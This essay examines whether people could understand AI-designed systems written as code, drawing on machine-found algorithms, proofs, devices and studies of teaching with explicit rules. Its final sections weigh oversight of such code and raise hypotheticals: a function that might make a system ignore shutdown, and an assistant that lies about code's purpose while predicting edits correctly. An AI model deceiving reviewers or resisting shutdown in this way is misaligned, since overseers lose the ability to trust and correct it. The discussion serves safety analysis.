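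*Media Monitor* reports doubts from two researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's figure needn't contradict Cammarata's, since someone could know what every neuron does and still not understand what millions of them do together.

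In a LessWrong reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models to find how many neurons each needs for a piece of text. The researchers kept only the most active neurons and allowed the model's prediction error to rise by 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest needed 21.5 percent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

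If both sets of results hold up, a large model would consist of a huge number of fairly ordinary parts, and the main obstacle to reading it would be its length. This is fairly weak evidence against the first premise. The 90 percent covers jobs that somebody can recognise, so any superhuman concept held by a single neuron would probably be among the unexplained few percent. A superhuman concept could also consist of the way many neurons work together, even if people can name each neuron's job.

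### Systems that learned from people

A simpler explanation for many of the human concepts in these networks is that people supplied them. Language models learn from text that people wrote, with human categories built into its vocabulary. Vision networks learn from photographs that people chose to take, and often from labels that people chose. *An ontology of representations*, another LessWrong post, argues that AI systems are converging on "the statistical signature of the human-scale world", as people have recorded it with their instruments and theories.

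This considerably weakens the evidence for convergence. When a vision network and a language model both represent wolves as similar to dogs, they may have learned either a fact about animals or how people photograph and describe them. This similarity is weak evidence about a future system that learns from its own experiments. Developers already train language models partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't require a model to use human concepts. None of these studies separates the effects of that training from those of human text.

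AlphaZero is the best exception to the pattern of concepts moving away from human ones as systems get stronger. It learned without human games and became far stronger than any person, yet McGrath and colleagues found many human concepts in its network. It might also have concepts that people lack, but a probe for a human concept such as king safety would never detect them. A network with every human chess concept would get the same score on such tests whether or not it also had a hundred new ones.

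## What ideas machine-made algorithms, devices and proofs have used so far

Anyone can inspect a finished algorithm or proof, whereas researchers have to infer which concepts a network contains. By December 2026, AI systems and simpler search programs had produced many algorithms and proofs, along with some working devices. These can help test the first two premises of the argument against readable code: that a strong designer will use concepts people lack, and that its designs will depend on those concepts. The cases below are sorted into ideas that specialists already had, ideas from more distant sources, new ideas that people then learned, and ideas that are still unexplained.

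### Familiar ideas

AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres contains nothing that an engineer would find strange. For each machine that could take a new job, it works out the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, p, and the share of its free memory, m. It then picks the machine with the lowest value of

p + m + p/m + m/p

The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room. The last two are lowest when p and m are equal, so they favour machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. A machine with no memory left can't do much with its spare processors. A job that would take a quarter of each resource scores 2.5, while one that would take half the processing power and a tenth of the memory scores 5.8. Engineers had worried about stranded processors and memory for years. AlphaEvolve contributed this formula, which it kept because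 it did well in simulations, not because anyone had derived it from a theory.

Lion, a rule for training neural networks, took longer to explain. Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google found it in 2023 by having a computer alter short programs and keep the ones that trained networks best. The search began from AdamW, a standard rule that people had designed. The winning program was cluttered. Software deleted the lines that had no effect, and the researchers then removed an arcsine and some other operations because networks trained just as well without them. That left three steps for each weight:

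1. Mix nine parts of a running average of past gradients with one part of the current gradient. (The gradient is how fast the network's error would rise if the weight rose.)
2. Move the weight by a fixed amount in the direction that reduces the error, ignoring the size of the mixture, and shrink the weight slightly.
3. Update the running average.

Engineers already used running averages, fixed-size moves and shrinkage. But nobody could explain what the combination did until later that year, when Lizhang Chen and colleagues showed that it reduces the error while keeping every weight below a certain size. The limit exists because the move in step 2 has a fixed size while the shrinkage is proportional to the weight, so a large enough weight loses more to shrinkage than any move can add.

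In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind published learning rules that a machine had also discovered, and that beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games. But these rules are neural networks. They take in an agent's recent experience and produce targets for it to learn towards, including targets for predictions whose meaning nobody fixed in advance. The researchers noticed that some of these predictions jumped shortly before large rewards, which is a useful clue to what they mean but doesn't explain them. The closest equivalent to deleting a line of Lion and seeing what changes is to switch off units in the network, but nobody knows what those units do.

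### Ideas from distant fields and old papers

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid has many such pairs if its spacing is chosen well. In a grid with spacing 1, a point deep inside has four others at distance 1, eight at distance √5 and sixteen at distance √65, because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways (1 + 64 and 16 + 49). Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns that last distance into one unit, so nearly every point is one unit from sixteen others. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than a grid of this kind.

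The model found one that does, using algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary whole numbers and fractions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, nobody had successfully applied its ideas to this problem before. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman called the result "definitely an intimidating construction", but people substantially improved on it within weeks. Four mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products, which they could hardly have done without understanding the idea. The connection to number theory was also less remote than it sounds, since Erdős's own grid depends on a fact about sums of squares.

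Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space by sending laser light down two long arms. In 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published fifty detector designs from a program called Urania, which adjusted mirrors, lasers and distances in a simulation. Adhikari recalled that early results "looked like alien things". His team took months to make sense of one design, which sent the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reached the sensor. The design probably used a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out in theory decades earlier but nobody had put into practice.

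Like the Jacobian counterexample, Urania's design looked stranger than the idea behind it. Urania did not use the Russian papers and seems to have found the same design principle from the physics alone, which is a small amount of evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

In the proof that VP ≠ VNP, released on 23 November 2026, a machine used an old method instead of one from a distant field. The *permanent* of a square table of numbers is the sum of all products that take exactly one number from each row and column. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, it is ad + bc. The *determinant* is the same sum with some minus signs, here ad − bc. People have long had a fast way to compute determinants. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that two classes of problem, VP and VNP, are different, and the AI proofs confirm this by showing that no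 comparably fast way exists to compute permanents. Anthropic published its proof first, and OpenAI followed within hours.

One long-running research programme had attacked this question with advanced geometry, which neither proof uses. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives his first impression that both proofs perform an elaborate compression and then diagonalise, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". To diagonalise is to build something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place, so that it cannot be on the list. Georg Cantor used this method in 1891. Any new idea is probably in the compression, though Aaronson stresses that he understands little of the proofs so far. The two companies' methods also looked similar to him, perhaps because the problem has one natural solution or because both models had learned from the same papers.

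### New ideas that people learned

Go is the clearest case of people learning a machine's new ideas. When the program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, which teachers recommend only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth line and won the game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. David Silver, who led the project, recalls in an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* that during training AlphaGo Zero discovered the human *joseki*, the corner sequences that Go players have refined over many centuries, and then replaced some of them with its own. Top players now study and use the machine's versions.

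Players could copy these sequences without understanding them, but memory alone can't easily explain how professional play changed. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined several million moves by professionals and found that their decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that departed from earlier games also became more common, and their quality improved.

*AI Finds A Way* also mentions experiments in quantum optics that physicists first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Krenn wrote a program that combined lasers, crystals and mirrors at random, and it found a way to entangle photons that he thought could not work. The design overlaps the photons' paths so that nobody can tell which crystal produced them. The effect dates back to a 1991 experiment, but Krenn's team developed it into a new general concept and used it to design more experiments themselves.

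The August 2026 result on prime numbers probably contains a new idea. The Riemann hypothesis places all of the zeta function's important zeros on a single line. Before the proof in November, mathematicians had tried to show that at least a certain percentage of them lie there. The proven figure passed 40 percent in 1989 and had reached only 41.6 percent by the summer of 2026, when an unreleased Claude model raised it to 67.2 percent. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, says in Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that the problem was "in need of a new real idea", which the result seems to provide. His opinion carries weight because he knows which ideas had already failed, though he gave it within days of the announcement. Scientific American reports that Claude first tried 650 ideas that didn't work, so a machine may find a new idea partly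 by trying many bad ones quickly.

Given a set of towns and the cost of each possible road, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of roads that connects them all. For decades, computer scientists had wanted an algorithm that finds it in *linear time*, meaning time proportional to the size of the input, without random choices. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one in November 2026, in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they credit the main ideas to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer. Their work is good evidence that people could learn the ideas, but it doesn't settle whether the ideas were new or only new to this problem.

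People have also written code for this problem that they didn't fully understand. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that no method of its kind could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they could not say how fast it was. Their program searches by brute force for the best procedures for very small networks, then uses them on the large one, so its speed depends on procedures that nobody has looked at. If the new algorithm gets information about costs only by comparing them, as the open problem requires, then Pettie and Ramachandran's program, published twenty-four years earlier, already ran in linear time.

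In October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic also found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a puzzle about n true-or-false variables. Each rule lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The exponential time hypothesis, proposed in 1999, implies that the exponent in any algorithm's running time is at least some fixed fraction of n. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly like n log log n/√(log n), which is a shrinking fraction of n as n grows, so the hypothesis is false.

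Other people understood this algorithm quickly. OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October, and three days later Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recommended Ryan O'Donnell's simpler version to readers who wanted to understand the proof. A more elementary refutation appeared within about a month (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 2026). Hundreds of other results had assumed the hypothesis, and *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that a weaker one could support many of them.

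People who aren't famous specialists can also learn from machine-made proofs. Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and nearly finished a master's degree in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that many of the ideas in his recent papers came from AI. He works through, simplifies and generalises each idea, and considers his final proofs easier to read than the machine's. He has been doing this with problems from Erdős's long list, many of which are much easier than the ones above.

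The first premise therefore already looks true, at least in a mild form. Machines have successfully used ideas that no person had thought of, though the clear examples so far are ideas that people could learn.

### Designs that remain unexplained

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. He used a chip whose connections software can rearrange. Over several thousand generations, he randomly varied the designs, tested each on the real chip and kept the better ones. The final circuit fitted into a hundred cells and had no clock, although engineers would normally use one to measure time. A few cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit did worse when he disabled them. It also did worse on a different part of the same chip.

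Thompson had a complete list of the connections, but the list treated the cells as ideal switches, and his circuit depended on the electrical quirks of one piece of silicon. He and Paul Layzell later explained much of how it worked, but not all. They were missing facts about the chip that the list left out, rather than a machine concept, because random variation has no concepts. Code could have the same problem if it relied on a quirk of the processor that runs it.

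In late 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton and colleagues in India described a way to design radio chips with AI. The method divides part of a chip into small squares and chooses which ones to fill with metal. A neural network predicts how each pattern will handle a radio signal, which is much faster than a full simulation, and a search program looks for better patterns. The resulting patterns look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said when Princeton announced the work.

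The engineers understand the physics and can simulate what happens when one square changes, but they can't say what a given patch of metal is for. A grid of 20 by 20 squares already allows more patterns than there are atoms in the observable universe, and nothing guarantees that the best ones follow a rule anyone could state. The patterns may be hard to explain only because they take so much calculation. But nobody has ruled out an underlying concept, and a good test would be to look for regularities in many successful patterns and see whether engineers could use them to design new ones by hand.

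A short design can be just as unexplained. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies two 4×4 tables of numbers with 49 multiplications and extends to larger tables. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for tables of complex numbers. Anyone can check it by multiplying out the brackets, but it is a list of coefficients that doesn't show why 48 is enough. About a month later Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic produced a version that avoids complex numbers. They could change the method and predict the result without having a simple reason for the number 48.

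The most important unexplained cases are recent. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the time needed to multiply large n×n matrices grows essentially as n to the power 9/4. The best human methods had an exponent of about 2.37, and many people expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI also determined almost exactly how many steps of a certain kind it takes to compute a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The next day, Aaronson warned in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that people might take years to understand solutions like these.

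In October he had described an even better candidate for a foreign concept. Dana Moshkovitz is an expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. She looked at a new code in OpenAI's proof about the conjecture and called the code "some alien craziness". Few people know the subject better, so her surprise means more than a layperson's would. But she reacted within the first day or so. Adhikari's team felt much the same about their detectors, and took months to find out that the idea was an old one.

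### Whether the new ideas were needed

The second premise is harder to judge, because a design can contain an unfamiliar idea and hardly depend on it. The previous record for minimum spanning trees was slower than linear time by a factor of at most about 4 for any network that could fit in the universe. Engineers who kept using a method from the 1950s instead of the new one would probably notice no difference.

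The 3-SAT algorithm is even less useful in practice. Its exponent, as a share of the number of variables n, halves only when n rises to about its fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), methods of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. A designer building a working system would have no reason to include such an algorithm, however brilliant it is.

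Lion offers a more direct test, because the researchers removed its odd operations and lost nothing. Few people have tried this on other machine-made designs. It would be worth doing routinely, because it could show which strange parts a reviewer can replace with familiar ones.

A proof usually depends on its new idea, and without that idea there is no proof until someone finds another route. Some devices also depend heavily on their unfamiliar parts. The Princeton group reported that its radio chips achieved performance that earlier designs had not. Small gains can matter too. AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is worth a great deal of money to Google, and a company that gave up a few such gains for readability might fall behind one that didn't. So the second premise is true of only some designs, and it seems weakest where people already have a good method and the machine improves it only slightly.

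### What the sample leaves out

People write about the cases they understand. OpenAI's release of 6 October contained 372 results, and when Aaronson described it the next day, people had understood almost none of them. The few with a good explanation by December are probably among the easier ones. Nobody reads a growing share of AI-written mathematics. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, complained to Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages in which an AI system has proved, checked and written up a result, and which no person will ever read. Nobody will notice if some of these papers contain an unlearnable concept.

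Another bias is that language models learned their mathematics from people, so they unsurprisingly use diagonalisation and number theory. The most baffling devices came from programs that were not trained on human writing and only searched for whatever performed well. Language models that learn more by trial and error may produce designs more like Thompson's circuit. AlphaGo Zero is somewhat reassuring, because people found its ideas useful even though it learned by trial and error.

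None of these designs is an advanced AI system that another AI wrote as code, and this is the biggest gap. The closest to a complete one is the Breakout player whose weights GPT-6 Astra wrote by hand, and a competent programmer could have thought of its plan. Otherwise, machines have mostly improved the systems that support a network. For example, AlphaEvolve rewrote part of the code that Google uses to train its Gemini models and cut the training time by about 1 percent. People can read that code, but any concepts the resulting Gemini model has still came from training and are stored in its weights.

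## Whether explicit form helps people learn unfamiliar concepts

Go players learned AlphaGo's ideas from its games, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero learned its ideas from solved puzzles. Neither group saw a definition of these ideas, because they existed only in a network's weights. A designer that wrote its successor as code would have to write out every step, and could define its concepts as separate functions. If definitions make unfamiliar concepts much easier to learn, then the fourth premise, that people cannot acquire such concepts with an acceptable amount of effort, is weaker for code than for networks.

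### Unfolding a definition

Suppose a program contains a function called `q17` that computes something no person has ever thought of. Its definition uses other functions, and their definitions use others. For the computer to run the program, this chain has to end in operations that every programmer knows, such as adding and comparing numbers. A reader can therefore *unfold* `q17` by replacing each name with its definition, and can trace every term back to something familiar.

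The reader can also run the function. The grandmasters had only four worked examples for each concept, but a reader of `q17` can try a thousand inputs in an afternoon. Someone who had never heard of common divisors could run the earlier divisor program on 10 and 15, then 14 and 21, then 9 and 16, and get 5, 7 and 1. They might soon notice that the answer always divides both inputs. They could then change a line and see which answers differ.

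This is the best argument that explicit form helps, and it makes it hard to believe that a concept in code could be beyond people in every sense. But unfolding quickly gets expensive. Consider a program that begins like this:

```
def c1(x): return step(step(step(x)))
def c2(x): return c1(c1(c1(x)))
def c3(x): return c2(c2(c2(x)))
```

Continuing in the same way up to `c10` takes ten short definitions, but `c10` unfolds into 3¹⁰ = 59,049 basic steps. A reader following one step per second would need more than sixteen hours. Twenty layers would produce about 3.5 billion steps, which would take 110 years.

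Now suppose that `step` adds 1. Then `c1` adds 3, `c2` adds 9 and `c3` adds 27. A reader who notices the pattern needs only a few seconds for each layer, and knows that `c10` adds 59,049 without unfolding it. They have learned what each layer does, so they can stop thinking about how it does it. If `step` were instead one update of Wolfram's Rule 30, the reader could describe `c10` only as 59,049 updates, because nobody knows a comparable summary.

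So a reader can use unfolding to check a concept against the concepts just below it, but they still have to learn those lower concepts. In a deep program, this means learning something at nearly every layer.

The designer also has to provide the layers, and AI systems may tend to skip them. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three AI models re-prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. The models could cite only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and earlier propositions. About 40 percent of their citations went to the definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13 percent in a standard English edition. When the models cited propositions, they tended to choose ones from further back. Their proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 in the edition.

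Much of the gap arises because the models were told to list everything they used, while the English edition often leaves basic assumptions unstated. About two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's proofs followed the same route as the human proof but at a different level of detail. Li and colleagues did not test whether people found the AI proofs harder to read. Still, if a designer wrote code in this style, readers would have fewer intermediate ideas to recognise and more steps to follow.

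### Rules that people can use but not find

In 1988 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed a standard that distinguishes readable results from results that people can learn. A *weak* machine learner gets better with more data. A *strong* one also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules or program text. An *ultra-strong* one also teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better on new cases than they would by studying the same data themselves. Writing explicit code is enough to make a learner strong, but not ultra-strong.

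*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to show a system meeting Michie's highest standard. Students had to work out from a few examples what counts as "exothermic" in a made-up chemistry problem. A program called Metagol had already learned the correct definition, four short rules in the programming language Prolog. Only one of the 22 students who looked for the definition themselves found it. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases before seeing Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards.

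Some of that rise could have come from practice, since the students took two similar tests. But another 21 students, assigned at random, saw the rules without looking for them first and averaged 4.33, far above 1.76. So the rules themselves made a large difference.

However, every student already knew the concept in another form. Muggleton and colleagues had taken the relation "grandparent" and replaced the people with invented chemicals. A student could also get the right answers by applying the four rules mechanically to a table of facts. The experiment is good evidence that people can use an explicit rule they could not find themselves, but weak evidence that they can learn a concept they don't already have.

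The team also gave 78 students Prolog programs for four family relations, each under the meaningless name `p`, and asked them what the relation was. On the hardest program, for "ancestor", students who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7 on questions about it, and those who got the name wrong averaged 3.08. But asking students to think of a name before answering the questions did not raise their scores, so finding the right name may be a sign of understanding more than a cause of it.

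In some versions of the task, the researchers added a helper function that meant "parent". This cut the program for "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three, but it helped only in the most difficult version, and even that benefit could easily have been chance. Programmers read code largely by recognising familiar patterns, and "parent" is a very familiar concept. If even a function this familiar made little difference, splitting a program into smaller functions will not by itself make unfamiliar concepts easy to understand.

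### Explanations that do harm

Showing people a machine's rules can also make them worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning* (2021). Players claimed territories on three islands, and won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two and three moves. In ordinary noughts and crosses, the rule for winning in two moves is to make two lines that each need only one more mark, while leaving the opponent with none. The opponent can then block only one. The rule for winning in three moves builds on that rule and has seven clauses when unfolded.

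The main trial compared two groups of 29 people recruited online, all with middling scores at the start. Both groups practised on nine positions and learned which moves were right. One group also got explanations of the moves, based on the program's rules. The explanations improved play in positions where a player could win in two moves (p = 0.028, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 percent of the time). They made no clear difference when the win was one move away, and people did worse after reading them when it was three moves away (p = 0.005).

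The team tested three kinds of position, so a cautious threshold for significance would be a p-value below about 0.017. Only the harm, not the benefit, meets it. Both results are uncertain because the groups were small and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a *cognitive window*. An explanation helps only if it is small enough to learn and using it takes less effort than solving the problem directly. A player who can win at once only needs to look for the winning territory, so a rule saves no effort. The rule for three moves is too big, and people probably learned only part of it. When asked to describe their strategies, online participants struggled to give more than about two clauses of this rule, and a small group of students struggled to give more than about four.

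One remedy is to teach the rule for two moves until learners can treat it as a single idea, and then teach the rule for three. Some evidence supports this. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, which sorts a list by merging shorter sorted lists.

In the game and sorting studies, the explanations of the machine's rules came from templates that experts wrote by hand, which would be slow to do for a large program. The 2025 study therefore tested explanations written by AI. Participants had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, and the best test splits the possible faults in half. If there are eight, a test that divides them four and four gives one bit of information, while one that divides them one and seven gives only 0.54 bits.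 The researchers also checked whether people could apply the same strategy to blocked water pipes and to finding a number in an ordered list.

The analysis covered 144 people. One group learned from practice alone, another also read explanations by the models DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a third read short explanations by experts. The three groups did about equally well in all three settings. Among the 56 people who started well, those who read the experts' explanations did better on circuits than the others, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirming.

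The AI judges did not predict these results. They rated AI-written explanations above the handmade ones that had worked in earlier studies. They also gave high marks to some explanations that ignored how the circuit was connected, even though the connections determine which faults a test can rule out. The researchers had to remove these by hand. Both models that wrote the explanations are now well behind the best, so newer ones might teach better. But anyone who relies on an AI system's rating of an explanation, without measuring what people can do afterwards, could make the same mistake with a newer model.

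### Learning without definitions

The professional Go players in Minkyu Shin and colleagues' 2023 study improved after superhuman programs appeared, even though these programs were neural networks that came with no explanation of their concepts. A 2021 study by Shin and others linked the improvement to programs that players could run themselves and that showed an evaluation of each possible move, so players had more to learn from than records of finished games. They could try a move and immediately see how much the program's estimate of their chances fell.

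This suggests that much of the benefit to learners comes from running a system on cases they choose, which they can also do with a network. Explicit code also lets them look inside a concept and change one part at a time. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps people learn a concept they really lack. An experiment could give one group an unfamiliar function to read and run, let another group only run it, and compare both groups on new cases. The short chess functions that Press and Golubev's language models wrote would be suitable.

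The fourth premise is therefore unproven as a general claim, and it looks false for some concepts. Several groups have learned something from a machine, sometimes within an hour, but the experiments with explicit rules used small and mostly familiar ideas, and the chess and Go players who learned newer ones were experts with years of practice. Explicit form probably makes each concept somewhat easier to learn, but it does not reduce the number of concepts. A large program could still take too much effort to understand, even if a patient reader could learn any single part of it.

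### Tutors that adapt to the learner

An AI tutor might reduce the effort required. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind want such a tutor to track what each learner knows and misunderstands. They borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that people learn most from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with guidance. In the island game, such a tutor would skip the rule for winning in one move and focus on the step from winning in two moves to winning in three.

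The mathematician Baker (2026) reports in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that AI has helped him understand mathematical ideas better. This is encouraging, but people can feel they understand something when they don't.

That is a good reason to test learners on new cases, as Kim and colleagues propose. For example, if the concept is what makes a language model rate an answer highly, the learner reads new answers and guesses which ones the model would rate highly. A learner who passes has learned at least part of the concept, rather than just repeating the tutor's summary on trust.

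Somebody other than the tutor should choose the test cases. Suppose a tutor describes the divisor program as subtracting the smaller number from the larger, and gives three examples: 18 and 12, 15 and 10, and 12 and 8. The program returns 6, 5 and 4, which all match the description. But if a learner tries 48 and 18, the program returns 6, not 30. This test exposes the oversimplification whether the tutor made it by accident or on purpose.

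Kim and colleagues acknowledge limits to the proposal. A conversation may leave out important behaviour, so they think direct inspection may be better when the stakes are high or a model might be deceptive. Even without deception, a model may give a wrong account of its behaviour, because models often lack access to the causes of what they do. Two people will also have different conversations with the tutor, which makes it hard for a group to agree on what they have learned.

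Explicit code would help with the last two problems. A tutor that explains a program does not have to explain its own workings, and everyone can read the same code. A learner can ask which lines the tutor's claim is about and test the claim.

### New words for machine concepts

Another proposal is to coin words for machine concepts. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim described how to add a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Researchers train the model's representation of that word on examples of a concept and leave the rest of the model unchanged. People can then use the word in their requests. A new word might, for example, name the model's standard for a good answer, which could differ slightly from what people mean by "good".

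A new word has the advantage of not suggesting a meaning the reader already has. A reviewer should probably worry more about a function called `harm` than about one called `q17`, because a reader who sees `harm` may assume that the machine's concept matches their own.

But people can use a word successfully without knowing what it means. Hewitt, Kim and colleagues later asked models to define the new words in ordinary language. They tested each definition by replacing the word with it in requests and checking whether the models' answers changed in the same way. This is a sensible way to tell a faithful definition from one that merely sounds good, but a definition can pass and still leave a person with no idea what the concept is. Some definitions contained words that seem unrelated to the concept but have the same effect on the model.

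### Digestion and the time it takes

Tutors and new words rely on a machine to explain concepts. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) wants people to do more of the explaining and get more credit for it. He divides the life of a proof into five stages. Mathematicians or machines find the proof, verify it, and write a clear account of it. Other mathematicians then digest the proof and use its ideas in their own work. Finally, it enters the textbooks, often in a different and more natural form. AI has greatly sped up finding and verifying proofs. Tao expects AI's explanations to improve as well, but thinks the move into textbooks will be the slowest stage and the hardest to speed up with AI.

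Tao also warns that an explanation can be too polished. People writing up a proof usually leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful intermediate result, and these show readers where to slow down. AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the new ones. He recalls that the mathematician Jean Bourgain's papers greatly frustrated him when he was young, and says that working through them taught him how Bourgain thought.

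Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample contains one of these traces. He admitted that he could not fully explain one step, which van Dobben de Bruyn later explained. A smoother account could have presented the calculation without comment and been just as correct, but readers might not have noticed that a reason was missing.

His rule of thumb is that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He considers a proof incomplete if no person can explain it properly, even if a computer has verified it. The rule guards well against simplified stories, because experts in the audience can ask about whatever the speaker left out, and a speaker who answers them well understands the result. Most other people will still be trusting the speaker, but the speaker will have been questioned by other experts.

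The difficulty with AI systems written as code is the time people need to understand them. Tao needed two days to explain a three-line counterexample, and Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years. If an AI designer produced a new version of itself every three months, and a team needed a year to understand each version from scratch, the team would fall three versions further behind every year.

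It could keep up if nine-tenths of the work carried over between versions, because each new version would then take only five or six weeks. This is a reason to make designers build from a library of concepts that people have already learned, and to limit how many new ones each version may add. Explicit form would make the limit easier to enforce, since reviewers could see which functions were new. But the designer could still hide an unfamiliar idea in a complicated arrangement of old functions. The limit would also probably reduce performance somewhat.

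### AI assistants as readers

People could also leave most of the reading to AI, as Hubinger suggested in reply to Olah's curve. Someone who wanted to know whether `q17` could ever make a system ignore a shutdown command could ask an assistant to read the code and report back, instead of studying the function themselves.

This might be the only practical way to deal with a concept that would take a lifetime to learn. But the person would then know what the assistant concluded without knowing why it was true. They would have to trust the assistant, and how reasonable that was would depend on what they could check.

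As one check, engineers can ask the assistant for a short, readable function that does the same job as `q17`, substitute it for the original, and see whether the system behaves differently. Goh had a similar standard in mind for readable versions of networks.

Testing can miss rare exceptions. If the two functions differ on one input in a million, a thousand random tests will miss the difference 99.9 percent of the time. For explicit code, the assistant can sometimes supply a formal proof that both functions give the same answer for every input. A person who trusts the proof checker and understands the short function then knows exactly what `q17` computes. But there may be no short function that is exactly equivalent, in which case the assistant would have to offer an approximation. A useful approximation would come with a proven limit on how wrong it could be.

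Reviewers could also choose a line of code, ask the assistant what would happen if they changed it, and then make the change. They could score the prediction without understanding the concept themselves. An assistant that had made up a plausible explanation would often predict the wrong result. But an assistant that understood the code could correctly predict the effect of every change and still lie about what the function was for. A second assistant from another company might expose the lie, though it might share the first one's blind spots if both had learned from similar data.

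A formal proof is safer in this respect, because the checker's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. But people still have to state what they want proved. They can probably define obeying a shutdown command in terms they understand, but defining what it means not to harm anyone is much harder. If they use the designer's function `harm` in the statement, the proof shows only that the system avoids whatever that function classifies as harm. An assistant can't settle whether this is what people meant, so somebody would have to learn the function's concept of harm well enough to judge.
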